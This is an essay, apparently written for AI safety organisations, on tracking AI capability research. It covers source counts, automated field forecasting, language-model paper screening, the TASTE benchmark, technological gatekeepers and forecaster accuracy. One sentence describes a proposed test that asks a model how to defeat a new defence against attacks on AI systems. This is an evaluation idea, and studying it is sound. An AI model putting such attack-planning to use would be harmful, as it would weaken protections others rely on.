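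Adding sources can also make things worse. Laursen and Salter's *Open for Innovation* (2006) used a survey of 2,707 British manufacturers to count how many of 16 outside sources, such as customers, universities and trade fairs, each firm drew on for ideas. The share of sales that came from new products rose with the number of sources up to about 11, then fell. Koput's *A Chaotic Model of Innovative Search* (1997) had suggested three reasons: a firm can have too many ideas to choose between, ideas can arrive when it cannot use them, and when there are so many, few get serious attention.

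The survey shows a correlation at one point in time, based on figures the firms reported themselves. The peak is also high, so most small safety organisations probably follow too few kinds of source. They should add new kinds, because a fifth newsletter about the same model releases means more reading but turns up hardly any relevant papers that the other four missed.

### Finding emerging fields automatically

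A team can also look first for groups of papers that are about to grow, and assess individual papers later. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, funded a large attempt at this called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), which began in 2011. The programme aimed to produce software that could spot emerging technical fields early by analysing scientific papers and patents in bulk, in more than one language, and give analysts the evidence for each field it picked.

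The research teams' systems worked in roughly the same way. They grouped related documents or tracked technical terms, then extracted signs of a field's condition from the text, such as whether new authors were joining, how authors wrote about the work they cited, and whether anyone had put the idea to practical use. A statistical model combined these signs to forecast how prominent the field or term would be some years later. The researchers could test the systems on past data by giving them only documents published up to a certain date and comparing the forecasts with what followed.

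McKeown and colleagues, one of the FUSE teams, reported such tests in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (2016). They used 3.8 million full papers and 48 million records containing only metadata such as titles, authors and citations. Features from the full text predicted a term's later impact significantly better than the metadata did, even though there were far more metadata records, and combining the two worked best. A team that screens only titles and citation counts therefore misses useful evidence.

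In *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (2020), Klavans, Boyack and Murdick divided the literature into small clusters of related papers and forecast which clusters would grow exceptionally over the next three years. They tested their forecasts against the targets of the FUSE programme, which Murdick had managed. They reported that their indicator beat those targets in six of nine major fields of science and met them in 10 of the 11 disciplines within computing.

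These are respectable results for a hard problem, but the software predicts growth in publications, which is only a stand-in for progress. A field can grow because it is fashionable. A forecast can also show a field fading because companies have stopped publishing what works, just when a safety organisation most needs to look at it. Three years is also a long time at the current pace of AI. These forecasts can help an organisation decide which subjects to cover and whom to hire, but not which 20 papers to read this month.

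### Language models as screeners

A small nonprofit can afford to have language models read every abstract and most of the full papers. How well the models do this depends heavily on the question they are asked.

Language models do best when the criteria are explicit. Medical researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, must screen thousands of abstracts against fixed rules about the patients, the treatment and the type of study. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language models for this work. It caught 96.7% of the eligible studies and correctly rejected 97.9% of the others. Two human reviewers, the usual arrangement, caught 81.7% and correctly rejected 98.1%. A filter with the system's error rates, applied to the 10,000 papers above, would return about 229 papers, including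 19 of the important ones. That is less than half as many papers as the first filter returned, with better recall.

But "does this paper matter?" is a much vaguer question than "did this trial include adults with diabetes?". *TastyBench* tested whether models could judge importance by showing them summaries of pairs of papers and asking which would gather citations faster. Models close to the frontier at the time did quite badly. *TastyBench* says that citation speed is probably a flawed proxy for research taste, which it defines as the ability to choose good projects. A reader of the forum version, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, asked whether a human researcher would score well either, and proposed a test that depends less on citations. It would take a model whose training data end just after a new defence against attacks on AI systems appeared, ask it how to beat the defence,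 and compare its answer with the attack that later worked.

Training a model on citation data seems to help. In 2026 researchers used 700,000 pairs of papers, one highly cited and one little cited, to train a model to judge which research has potential. It predicted impact better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both much more general models, and it kept its advantage on papers from later years and from fields it had not seen. A small team could use such a model to rank a long list of papers. However, the model has learned to predict citations, and researchers cite papers for many reasons unrelated to danger.

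An organisation can partly solve this problem by replacing the vague question of whether a paper matters with several narrow ones, such as whether it reports that a small model matches a much larger one, describes a way to train agents on longer tasks, or gives results on a test of hacking or biology. A language model can answer these from the text, and a person can check its answers in a minute or two. Whoever writes the questions still has to judge what matters, and the method will miss papers that are important for reasons nobody thought of.

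### The TASTE test

The closest test of whether AI models can pick out the papers that matter is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which tested whether they could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The study started with 93 proposals that people had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions.

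Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each set, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

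The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, but most of the other models did not improve with more effort. The benchmark's creators think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

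Baig and colleagues also examined why models failed, and some of their findings apply to using a model to rank papers. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues gave them examples of the researchers' past choices, some models improved and others did not, and the models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. If a team gives a model a list of its past favourites, the model may imitate them in a similarly crude way, which would add to the bias towards the familiar that Piezunka and Dahlander found.

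The human figure also needs care, because before discussion the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, and only among judgements made with strong confidence. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one critic pointed out that the models couldn't discuss the proposals. Another calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models couldn't search the web. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Fable 5 also did considerably better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which is closer to a monitor's task of comparing unrelated papers.

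TASTE is only indirect evidence about capability monitoring because it concerns plans for safety research. Capability papers should be easier to judge, since they usually report a result, often a score that readers can compare with earlier ones. But the team still has to decide whether the result should change what the organisation does, and a score can't determine that. For that decision, the evidence supports using models to shortlist papers and people to choose from the shortlist.

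The low agreement between people also undermines the triage table, which is based on the assumption that everyone would pick the same 20 papers. Two colleagues who sort the same 39 papers separately may produce quite different lists, and the team would not learn this if each paper had only one reader. Having two people read the last few dozen papers and discuss any they disagree on takes perhaps a day a month. In the TASTE data, some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the text.

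## Who brings outside knowledge into an organisation?

Once a team has found the few papers that matter, somebody has to explain them to colleagues who will never read them. Studies of industrial laboratories going back to the 1960s suggest that most staff learn of outside developments from a handful of well-connected colleagues. Researchers call these people gatekeepers, in the sense that they let knowledge in. They have many contacts inside and outside the organisation, and can put what outsiders say into terms that insiders use.

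### The two-step flow

Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to know which sources of ideas led engineers to good solutions. In *The Differential Performance of Information Channels in the Transfer of Technology* (1966), he studied 19 projects in which the US government had paid two or three industrial laboratories to work on the same problem, such as designing a vehicle to explore the Moon. Each week the lead engineers recorded how likely they were to adopt each possible solution, and they later told Allen's team where the ideas had come from. Technical staff at the government agency then judged which laboratory had solved each part of the problem better.

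They picked a winner in 27 cases. Outside experts, such as consultants, had contributed to seven of the 27 losing solutions and only two of the winners. Other research within the same laboratory had contributed to six winners and two losers. These numbers are small, but Allen had already seen a similar pattern in 14 of 15 competitions for government research contracts, where teams that relied more on outside sources tended to write worse proposals.

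Allen doubted that the advice itself did the damage. Laboratories with fewer technical staff used outside sources more, so the teams that asked for help were probably weaker to begin with. But help from inside the laboratory seemed to make up for that weakness better than outside help did. Allen thought this was because people who work together develop what he called a coding scheme, a shared set of terms and assumptions for describing their problems. It makes conversation among them quick and accurate, but conversation with anyone else harder. This is worse when neither side notices the difference. For example, a policy analyst might ask an engineer whether a model is "safe", meaning whether people could lose control of it, and get an answer about how often it refuses harmful requests, without either of them noticing the misunderstanding.

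The sociologist Warren Hagstrom studied 179 prominent academic scientists and found that those who talked more with people outside their own departments published more. The association was 0.85 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.42 for contact within the department. Hagstrom counted only contact within a scientist's own discipline, so the people talking shared a technical language. Allen concluded that an organisation's boundary is a serious obstacle mainly when people on either side of it use different technical language.

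Allen suggested a two-step remedy, in which a few people who understand both coding schemes take in outside information and then retell it to colleagues in familiar terms. In 1966 he could say only that such "technological gatekeepers" might exist, but later studies found them. Allen and Stephen Cohen reported in 1969 that, in two laboratories, the people who supplied their colleagues with information either had more outside contacts or read more than everyone else. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, which cover more laboratories, report that the people who communicated most with colleagues read significantly more refereed journals in nine laboratories out of ten, and had more regular outside contacts in all seven where researchers measured this. They were also among the best technical performers, and most were first-level supervisors or below.

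The gatekeeper role also seems to stay with the same people. *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development* (Taylor, 1977) followed 184 engineers in one laboratory for five years, during which managers reorganised the laboratory and gave people new assignments. The two-step flow, in which gatekeepers take in outside information and pass it to colleagues, persisted throughout.

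### Do gatekeepers improve the work?

None of this showed that gatekeepers improve an organisation's work. Katz and Tushman (1980), in *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major R&D Facility*, tested whether they do at the research site of a large American company, where 345 professionals each worked on one of some 60 projects.

On one randomly chosen day a week for fifteen weeks, the professionals noted everyone they had talked to about work, inside and outside the laboratory. The response rate was 93%. Katz and Tushman could check conversations inside the laboratory by comparing both people's notes, and 68% of the reported conversations appeared in both. They could not check outside conversations this way, and they did not count written messages.

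They defined a gatekeeper as anyone in the top fifth of the staff both for contacts within the department and for contacts outside the company. Twenty projects had a gatekeeper and 40 had none. The laboratory's two directors and seven department managers rated the technical performance of the projects they knew on a seven-point scale.

Projects with a gatekeeper scored 4.70 on average and projects without one scored 4.53, a gap that could easily be chance. But the results varied by type of work. Development projects, which combine known ideas into new products, were rated higher when they included a gatekeeper (r = .51, where r is a correlation from −1 to 1 and 0 means no relationship). Research projects, which produce more general knowledge, for instance about the physics of glass, were rated lower when they included one (r = −.47). Projects that improved existing products, which Katz and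 Tushman called technical service, were rated about the same either way.

Katz and Tushman's explanation for the difference builds on Allen's. Glass physicists everywhere share most of their terms and methods, so members of a research project can talk directly to their counterparts elsewhere, and an intermediary adds little. A development team's problem depends on its own company's products and equipment, which an outsider doesn't know. Technical service teams face the same difficulty, so Katz and Tushman had expected gatekeepers to help them too. When the results didn't show this, they suggested that senior managers can keep technical service staff informed because the technology is older and more stable. That may be right, but they did not test it.

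Katz and Tushman also studied contact between ordinary project members and outsiders. The table shows how strongly the amount of this contact correlated with the managers' ratings. It excludes the gatekeeper's contacts or, in projects without a gatekeeper, the supervisor's.

| Type of project | Correlation where there was a gatekeeper | Correlation where there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Research | .37 (5 projects) | .70 (9 projects) |
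| Development | .55 (8 projects) | −.21 (15 projects) |
| Technical service | .64 (7 projects) | −.03 (16 projects) |

Development projects with a gatekeeper tended to be rated higher the more their other members talked to outsiders, while those without one tended to be rated somewhat lower. The negative link was clearer when the supervisor's contacts were included (−.45). Katz and Tushman inferred that gatekeepers coach their colleagues, so that more of the team can benefit from talking to outsiders. A supervisor's authority was no substitute for this. On technical service projects, for example, the more that supervisors who were not gatekeepers talked to outsiders, the worse their projects were rated.

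The groups are very small, which weakens all these results. The correlation of .51 across 23 development projects has a 95% confidence interval of about .12 to .76. For the correlation of −.47 across 14 research projects, the interval is about −.80 to .08, so gatekeepers may have made no difference to research. The evidence that they help development work is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they hinder research.

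The study also cannot show whether gatekeepers caused the differences in project performance, because nobody assigned them to projects at random. Katz and Tushman found no significant differences in age, education or time on the project between the groups they compared, but strong engineers may attract both outside contacts and promising projects. Teams in difficulty may contact more outsiders, as Allen suspected the weaker laboratories did. The managers' ratings may also be biased, because a manager may think better of a project that includes a well-known colleague. That bias would probably have raised the ratings of research projects too, but research projects with gatekeepers were rated lower.

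In an earlier paper on the same laboratory, *External Communication and Project Performance* (1979), Katz and Tushman reported that the pattern held under different environmental conditions. They were mainly interested in whether a project's surroundings were stable or changing. This gives some reassurance about applying the pattern to AI, although change in a 1970s laboratory was probably much slower.

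### Can managers appoint a gatekeeper?

By the late 1980s, companies had begun to appoint gatekeepers. *Do nominated boundary spanners become effective technological gatekeepers?* (Nochur and Allen, 1992) examined how this worked at one large company, where managers had formally assigned technical staff to bring new technologies from the central research laboratory into the operating units. A boundary spanner is anyone whose contacts link an organisation, or part of one, to the world outside it.

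The scheme was only partly successful. The appointees had more contact with the research laboratory than their colleagues and were more likely to adopt its new technologies in their own work, which is the first of Allen's two steps. But they were not effective at the second step, passing those technologies on to the rest of the technical staff.

Katz and Tushman had expected almost the reverse difficulty. They thought managers could not order anyone to take an interest in outside technology, because people either have that interest or they don't. Managers could, they argued, strengthen the internal half of the role, for example by giving gatekeepers desks where colleagues would easily run into them. The later study may have found something different because its "outside" was another part of the same company, which is much easier to approach than a rival firm. Managers may also have chosen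 people who already knew the research laboratory, in which case the appointment did not create the contacts.

Other studies suggest why the second step is hard to assign. Colleagues bring a gatekeeper half-formed ideas and mistakes, and Katz and Tushman warned that colleagues will stop if they think somebody is evaluating them. Giving the gatekeeper an official title makes them more likely to think so. The relationships also take a long time to build, since all the gatekeepers in the laboratory Katz and Tushman studied had been on their current projects for almost two years or more. Large companies with formal scouting units have had similar trouble getting colleagues to use what the scouts find.

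Managers can still do a good deal without appointing people. Katz and Tushman recommended checking whether each important technology has someone who already follows it and talks about it, and making sure those people are working on the right projects. They should be easy to find, since according to the MIT slides everyone in a laboratory knows who they are.

### Splitting the job between two people

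The early studies come from a time when engineers who wanted outside news had to telephone someone, attend a conference or find the right journal. In *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D; reconsidering the technological gatekeeper* (2010), Whelan, Teigland and colleagues asked whether gatekeepers were still necessary when everyone had a web browser. They studied the Irish research and development group of an American medical-device company.

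Of the group's 76 members, 70 answered a short questionnaire. They reported which colleagues they discussed technical matters with at least once a week, and how often they used personal contacts, the internet and academic publications to find information. Whelan and colleagues counted a link between two people only if both had reported it. They then classified people much as Katz and Tushman had, by whether each person was in the top fifth for internal contact, use of outside sources, or both.

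Only four people were in the top fifth both for use of outside sources and for connections inside the organisation. Ten more were in the top fifth only for outside sources, and another ten only for internal connections. If the two were unrelated, about three of the 70 people would have been in both top fifths by chance. Use of outside sources was therefore a poor guide to whether colleagues talked to someone. In Allen's early studies, by contrast, the people with the most internal contacts almost always had the most external ones too, and nearly 20% of staff were gatekeepers.

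In *An Examination of Talent Management Concepts in Knowledge Intensive Settings*, Whelan, Collings and Donnellan (2009) found much the same among 42 engineers, only two of whom did the whole job.

Whelan and colleagues interviewed 11 members of the Irish group to find out how news got from one kind of specialist to the other. It usually took several steps.

1. Somebody with deep knowledge of a narrow subject finds a development, usually online. Of the people who used outside sources most, 79% used the internet for this every day, compared with 29% who read academic publications daily and 21% who consulted an outside colleague daily.
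2. That person checks that the information is reliable, then takes it to a well-connected colleague with broader knowledge of the group's work.
3. The well-connected colleague works out who could use it and sends them an email with the material attached. One or two sentences at the top explain why it matters to the person receiving it.
4. If the recipient is interested, the two of them meet to discuss what to do with it.

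The short explanation in the third step mattered because the engineers received so much email. Many had set their software to show only the first two or three lines of each message, and they were likely to delete anything that did not interest them there. Recipients needed to know how a development related to their own project, so a summary of it would not have been enough. An analyst who forwards a new test result to someone who has written a policy paper faces the same problem. The recipient would probably be more likely to read a message that begins "This cuts the eight months of notice in your hospital plan to about five" than one that begins "New hacking scores for open-weight models".

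The second person often did more than pass the idea on. One engineer in the group had heard of a new plastic for toothpaste containers and thought it might make catheters more flexible, but none of the prototypes worked. The engineer then consulted Chris (not his real name), who was one of the best-connected people in the group but had little exposure to outside sources. Because Chris knew the rest of the group's work, he saw that an unusual technique a technician had used to make one of the prototypes might suit a different job, crimping stents. It worked well enough for the company to apply for a patent.

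Whelan and colleagues put the split down to the volume of material online. The people who searched it well told them that separating the valuable from the worthless took a lot of time, which left less for talking to colleagues. This explanation is plausible, but the study has no comparison group without the internet. The change in measurement may also explain part of the difference from older studies. Katz and Tushman counted only conversations with outsiders, so their gatekeepers had to be sociable. An engineer who spends an hour a day on trade websites and speaks to nobody would not count as well connected outside by their 1980 measure, but could by the one Whelan and colleagues used when they collected their data in 2008.

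The study measured how often people communicated, without trying to judge whether the information was useful, and had no performance ratings. It therefore doesn't show whether two specialists do the job as well as one gatekeeper. Each handover adds a chance for an item to get lost. One interviewee said she relied on a single colleague, whom the paper calls Dan, to know who might want her finds. If Dan had left, she would have had to find another way to reach those people.

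Whelan, Collings and Donnellan advise against formally appointing people to either role. They suggest relieving staff who already follow outside developments of routine administration and giving them priority for conferences. They would put well-connected staff on several projects at once so that they meet more people. The 2010 study also advises managers to make sure the two kinds of specialist know each other.

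### Applying this to safety organisations

These studies all concern engineers and scientists in commercial laboratories. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of contacts at an AI safety organisation, so what follows is inference.

Alignment researchers mostly have the same training as capability researchers, use the same software and read the same papers. On Katz and Tushman's account they resemble the glass physicists, so it is probably best to let them all talk directly to capability researchers instead of routing news through one colleague. Policy staff resemble the development engineers, because their work depends on things an AI researcher is unlikely to know, such as how a particular ministry makes decisions, so they probably need someone to translate the research for them. If gatekeepers do coach their colleagues, a good one would also take policy staff to meetings with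 engineers until the staff could manage some of those conversations alone.

The dividing line probably depends more on the kind of work than on the job title. An evaluator building a test for a particular agency has a technical background, but the project is development in Katz and Tushman's sense, with its own formats, deadlines and customer. Capability research has also become more local as companies publish less about their methods. Someone outside a company can discuss a published training method with its inventors as a fellow scientist. But work on the company's internal models depends on tools and terms that it may never have described in public, so even an alignment researcher may find that work hard to follow.

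Secrecy creates a further problem that the laboratory studies did not examine. A gatekeeper's best contacts may be former colleagues at AI companies, who can sometimes speak only in confidence. The gatekeeper then learns things that the organisation is not allowed to use and cannot pass them on to colleagues. Evaluators who work inside the companies face the same problem under formal agreements.

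There is a little evidence on this from safety organisations. The AI Security Institute acted as a translator for the British government with its primer and its letter to the Prime Minister. It worked quickly, though its reader had asked for the advice. CSET tried direct contact through its expert workshop on automated AI research. It took half a year to publish the results, but it is unclear from this case whether a translator would have been faster.

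Even people who share a language gain from talking. The safety researchers who rated proposals for the TASTE test agreed more often after discussing them. The Irish engineers told Whelan and colleagues that they used email to alert each other to a development, but had to meet to work out how to apply it.

In a nonprofit with five staff, passing on outside knowledge may take only a remark over lunch, and the main risk is that the one person with outside contacts resigns. The laboratory findings apply better to larger bodies, such as government institutes or policy institutes whose technical and legal staff sit in separate teams. Many of these are young, though, and earlier studies seldom found gatekeepers with less than five years in their organisation. The AI Security Institute is only three years old. Hiring somebody straight from an AI company brings in contacts and technical knowledge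 at once, but that person will not yet know what colleagues are working on. The MIT slides describe a similar problem among engineers visiting from abroad, who had excellent foreign contacts but too few local ones to act as gatekeepers between countries. Engineers who had worked abroad and then come home did better in that role. An established employee who spends a year at an AI company and returns might likewise be more useful than a new recruit, although no one has tested this.

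Language models can take over part of the first step, since they can read far more abstracts than any analyst. It is less clear whether they can do the second. A model could draft the two sentences that explain why a paper matters to a colleague's project if it had an accurate description of the project. It would have more trouble doing what Chris did, because he noticed a detail of a failed prototype, and people often don't write such details down.

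## Should the monitors be specialists or generalists?

In the Irish engineering group, the people who found new developments knew one narrow subject deeply, and the colleagues who saw how to use those developments knew a little about everybody's work. A safety organisation that can pay for only one monitor has to choose between the two. A specialist in how companies train AI agents can tell whether a new paper reports an advance or renames an old method. A generalist who also knows something about hospitals or arms control is more likely to notice that the advance matters in those fields.

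*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) reviews psychological evidence for both specialists and generalists. In 1982 Chi and colleagues found that expert physicists sort physics problems by the principle involved, while beginners sort them by the features the question mentions. A beginner reading AI papers might file one about a coding agent with other coding papers and not see that its training method would work just as well for hacking.

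But experts can also get stuck in familiar methods. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, which could all be solved with the same method. He then gave them puzzles that could be solved with either that method or a much simpler one. None of the people who had done all five found the simpler method. When Luchins warned another group to be careful after the same five puzzles, more than 60% found it.

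### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili suspected that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether specialists or generalists do better because they covered fields moving at different speeds. In a slow field, specialists run out of new ways to combine what they know, and generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. In a fast field, specialists absorb new material sooner, while generalists struggle to keep up in several fields at once. Good researchers also make their own fields move faster, so comparing fast fields with slow ones would not be enough to test this. The test needed an outside event that sped up some fields and not others.

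Before the Soviet Union collapsed, its mathematicians were among the best in the world, but the government restricted their travel and kept them from publishing abroad, so foreigners knew little of their work. They had contributed more to some subfields than to others, most of all to integral equations and then to Fourier analysis. In 1990 Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the New York Times about a problem that had resisted 20 years of effort. Nobody in America who might have known the answer had been able to help, and then a Soviet colleague explained that scientists there had done a lot of work on such problems. People outside the AI companies may now be similarly unaware of relevant work done inside them.

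Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians from 1980 to 2000, using a database of the world's mathematical publications. They left out Soviet authors and papers with a Soviet co-author, and kept only people who had published at least four papers before the Soviet Union collapsed.

They measured how broad each person was from the papers of the 1980s, which the database sorts into 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics. The index is

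breadth = 1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²),

where each s is the share of the person's papers in one subfield. Someone with ten papers, half in one subfield and half in another, has two shares of 0.5. Their squares add up to 0.5, the square root of which is 0.71, so the index is 0.29. Someone with all ten papers in one subfield scores 0. Teodoridis and colleagues called people who scored 0 specialists and people in the top tenth, above 0.290, generalists. The mathematician with two subfields therefore only just counts as a generalist.

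They measured output by counting each paper as one plus the number of citations it had received by 2014. Then they compared how each person's output changed after 1989 for specialists and generalists, both in the fields that Soviet work affected most and in the rest. The table puts the results on one scale, treating all four groups as equal before the collapse and setting generalists in the slower fields at 100 afterwards.

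| | Slower fields | Faster fields |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

In the slower fields, specialists' output, weighted by citations, fell by 22% relative to that of generalists. In the faster fields, specialists made a further relative gain of 83%, which put them about 43% ahead (0.78 × 1.83 = 1.43). Their lead was about 26% on a plain count of papers, so they published more papers and other mathematicians also cited those papers more.

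The pattern held when Teodoridis and colleagues matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar records before the Soviet collapse. It also held among mathematicians in Japan, where no Soviet mathematicians are known to have settled, so competition with emigrants for jobs probably does not explain the pattern. The gap showed no sign of opening before 1989.

It is less clear how much of this applies to monitoring, because the study measured how much research people produced, and monitors only have to follow it. Most of the gap in the faster fields came from generalists falling behind. They produced 37% less than generalists in slower fields, while specialists produced only 16% more than specialists in slower fields. Teodoridis and colleagues attribute part of the generalists' loss to competition. Generalists in the faster fields had about a third fewer collaborators than those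 in slower ones, and a mathematician who reaches a result second gets little credit for it. Monitors don't have to reach results first, so generalists would probably lose some of their handicap in monitoring, though they would still find it hard to keep up.

However, the generalists in the study were professional mathematicians working in a few neighbouring subfields. A policy analyst who covers AI, biosecurity and trade is much more of a generalist, and would very likely have more trouble with a technical paper than they did.

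Teodoridis and colleagues also warn that their result may not apply when a discovery overturns the foundations of a field. Specialists may then resist the discovery, and their problem-solving habits may no longer help. For example, a specialist in larger training runs might be slow to accept a method that achieves the same gain with much less computing power.

### Experts against superforecasters

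A monitor's job is more like forecasting than proving theorems. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in subjects such as AI and climate, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. Superforecasters are the closest match to generalist monitors in this research, although the organisers choose them for accuracy, not breadth.

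By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these questions were about AI capabilities. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

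| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. All four questions depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so the experts' lead is closer to one success than to four.

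Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, but the experts were less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both subjects, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They may therefore have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

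Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the program either. The program had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

A more recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October and ranked the groups in the same order. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In Todd's view, it would have worked well to assume that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. These leaders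 see internal models, which outside specialists can't learn about by reading. But they also have products to sell and money to raise, and the same optimism would have misled a monitor in a slower period.

### What AI specialists misjudged

AI specialists seem to be less reliable about what AI does outside their own subject. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the predictions of 421 people in an AI Digest survey. About three-quarters had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Cotra, whose January forecast of METR's time horizon proved too low within two months, came third.

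The median forecasts were very close on machine learning and mathematics. Forecasters expected AI to score 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1, and the result was 1.13. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model got 40.7%. But on Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

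Some of the low Cybench forecasts came from people who had not extended the existing trend. Others came from people who thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, which is a judgement more about business and politics than about machine learning. A generalist might have judged that better. But Epoch AI also mentions research in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biology, so neither breadth nor knowledge of the affected field was enough there.

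### The later panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a larger group for monthly forecasts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's results do not fully agree with the tournament's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on one important question. Their median date for an AI system that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Since the summer of 2025, superforecasters had also raised their average forecast of how much AI will have affected society by 2040 by more than experts had, by 0.39 compared with 0.20 on a ten-level scale. Some of this was catching up,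 because they had started lower. Superforecasters' slowness about AI in 2022 was evidently not a fixed trait, so an organisation should not choose its monitors based on the tournament alone.

Experts and superforecasters were almost equally wrong about progress by the end of 2026. The 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. If the 80% horizon doubled every 129 days, as the 50% horizon had been doing, extending the trend from April would have given nearly six hours by the end of December.

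Another difficulty is that a good forecaster may answer a question that is not quite the one a monitor cares about. For example, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a large prize. Experts gave 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, with the top quarter giving at least 50% for 2030 and the bottom quarter 10% or less.

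Forecasters with high estimates often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be a year and a half away, while those with low estimates mostly ignored or dismissed it. Specialist knowledge did not always help. One expert in the field wrote that current AI seemed unable to do such creative mathematics at all.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* how he reached 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. The 2% came from the prize's rules, because the mathematics institute that awards it waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. The 40%, twice the panel's median, depended mainly on how seriously he took the DeepMind remark. He had to read carefully and judge a source, neither of which required advanced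 mathematics.

According to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. Because of the two-year rule, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, so Mayland's 2% was a good forecast. But a safety organisation that took 2% or 10% as the chance of AI doing mathematics at that level by 2027 would have been badly misled.

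### Dividing the work

The evidence favours specialists for judging whether an advance is real and how quickly its subfield is moving. AI experts have usually predicted AI capabilities more accurately than superforecasters have. Since one person cannot specialise in all of capability research, a small team should probably closely follow the two or three subfields most relevant to its decisions and rely on public indexes for the rest.

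There is less evidence about who should work out what an advance means for a hospital or a ministry. The mathematicians' results suggest that breadth is more useful where things change slowly, as they do in most ministries. But the failures on biology suggest that the team also needs someone who knows the affected field and can question the AI specialist about it, though none of these studies tested such pairs.

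The team can share the forecasting by collecting each person's estimate separately, taking the median and comparing it with the trend line. If the median is far below the trend, as it was for the 80% horizon, the forecasters should have to explain why they expect a slowdown.

Software can now do some of this work. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question whether such programs are as good at conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another. Safety organisations often need conditional forecasts, for instance to estimate how much likelier an attack on a hospital becomes once an open-weight model reaches a certain level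 of hacking skill.

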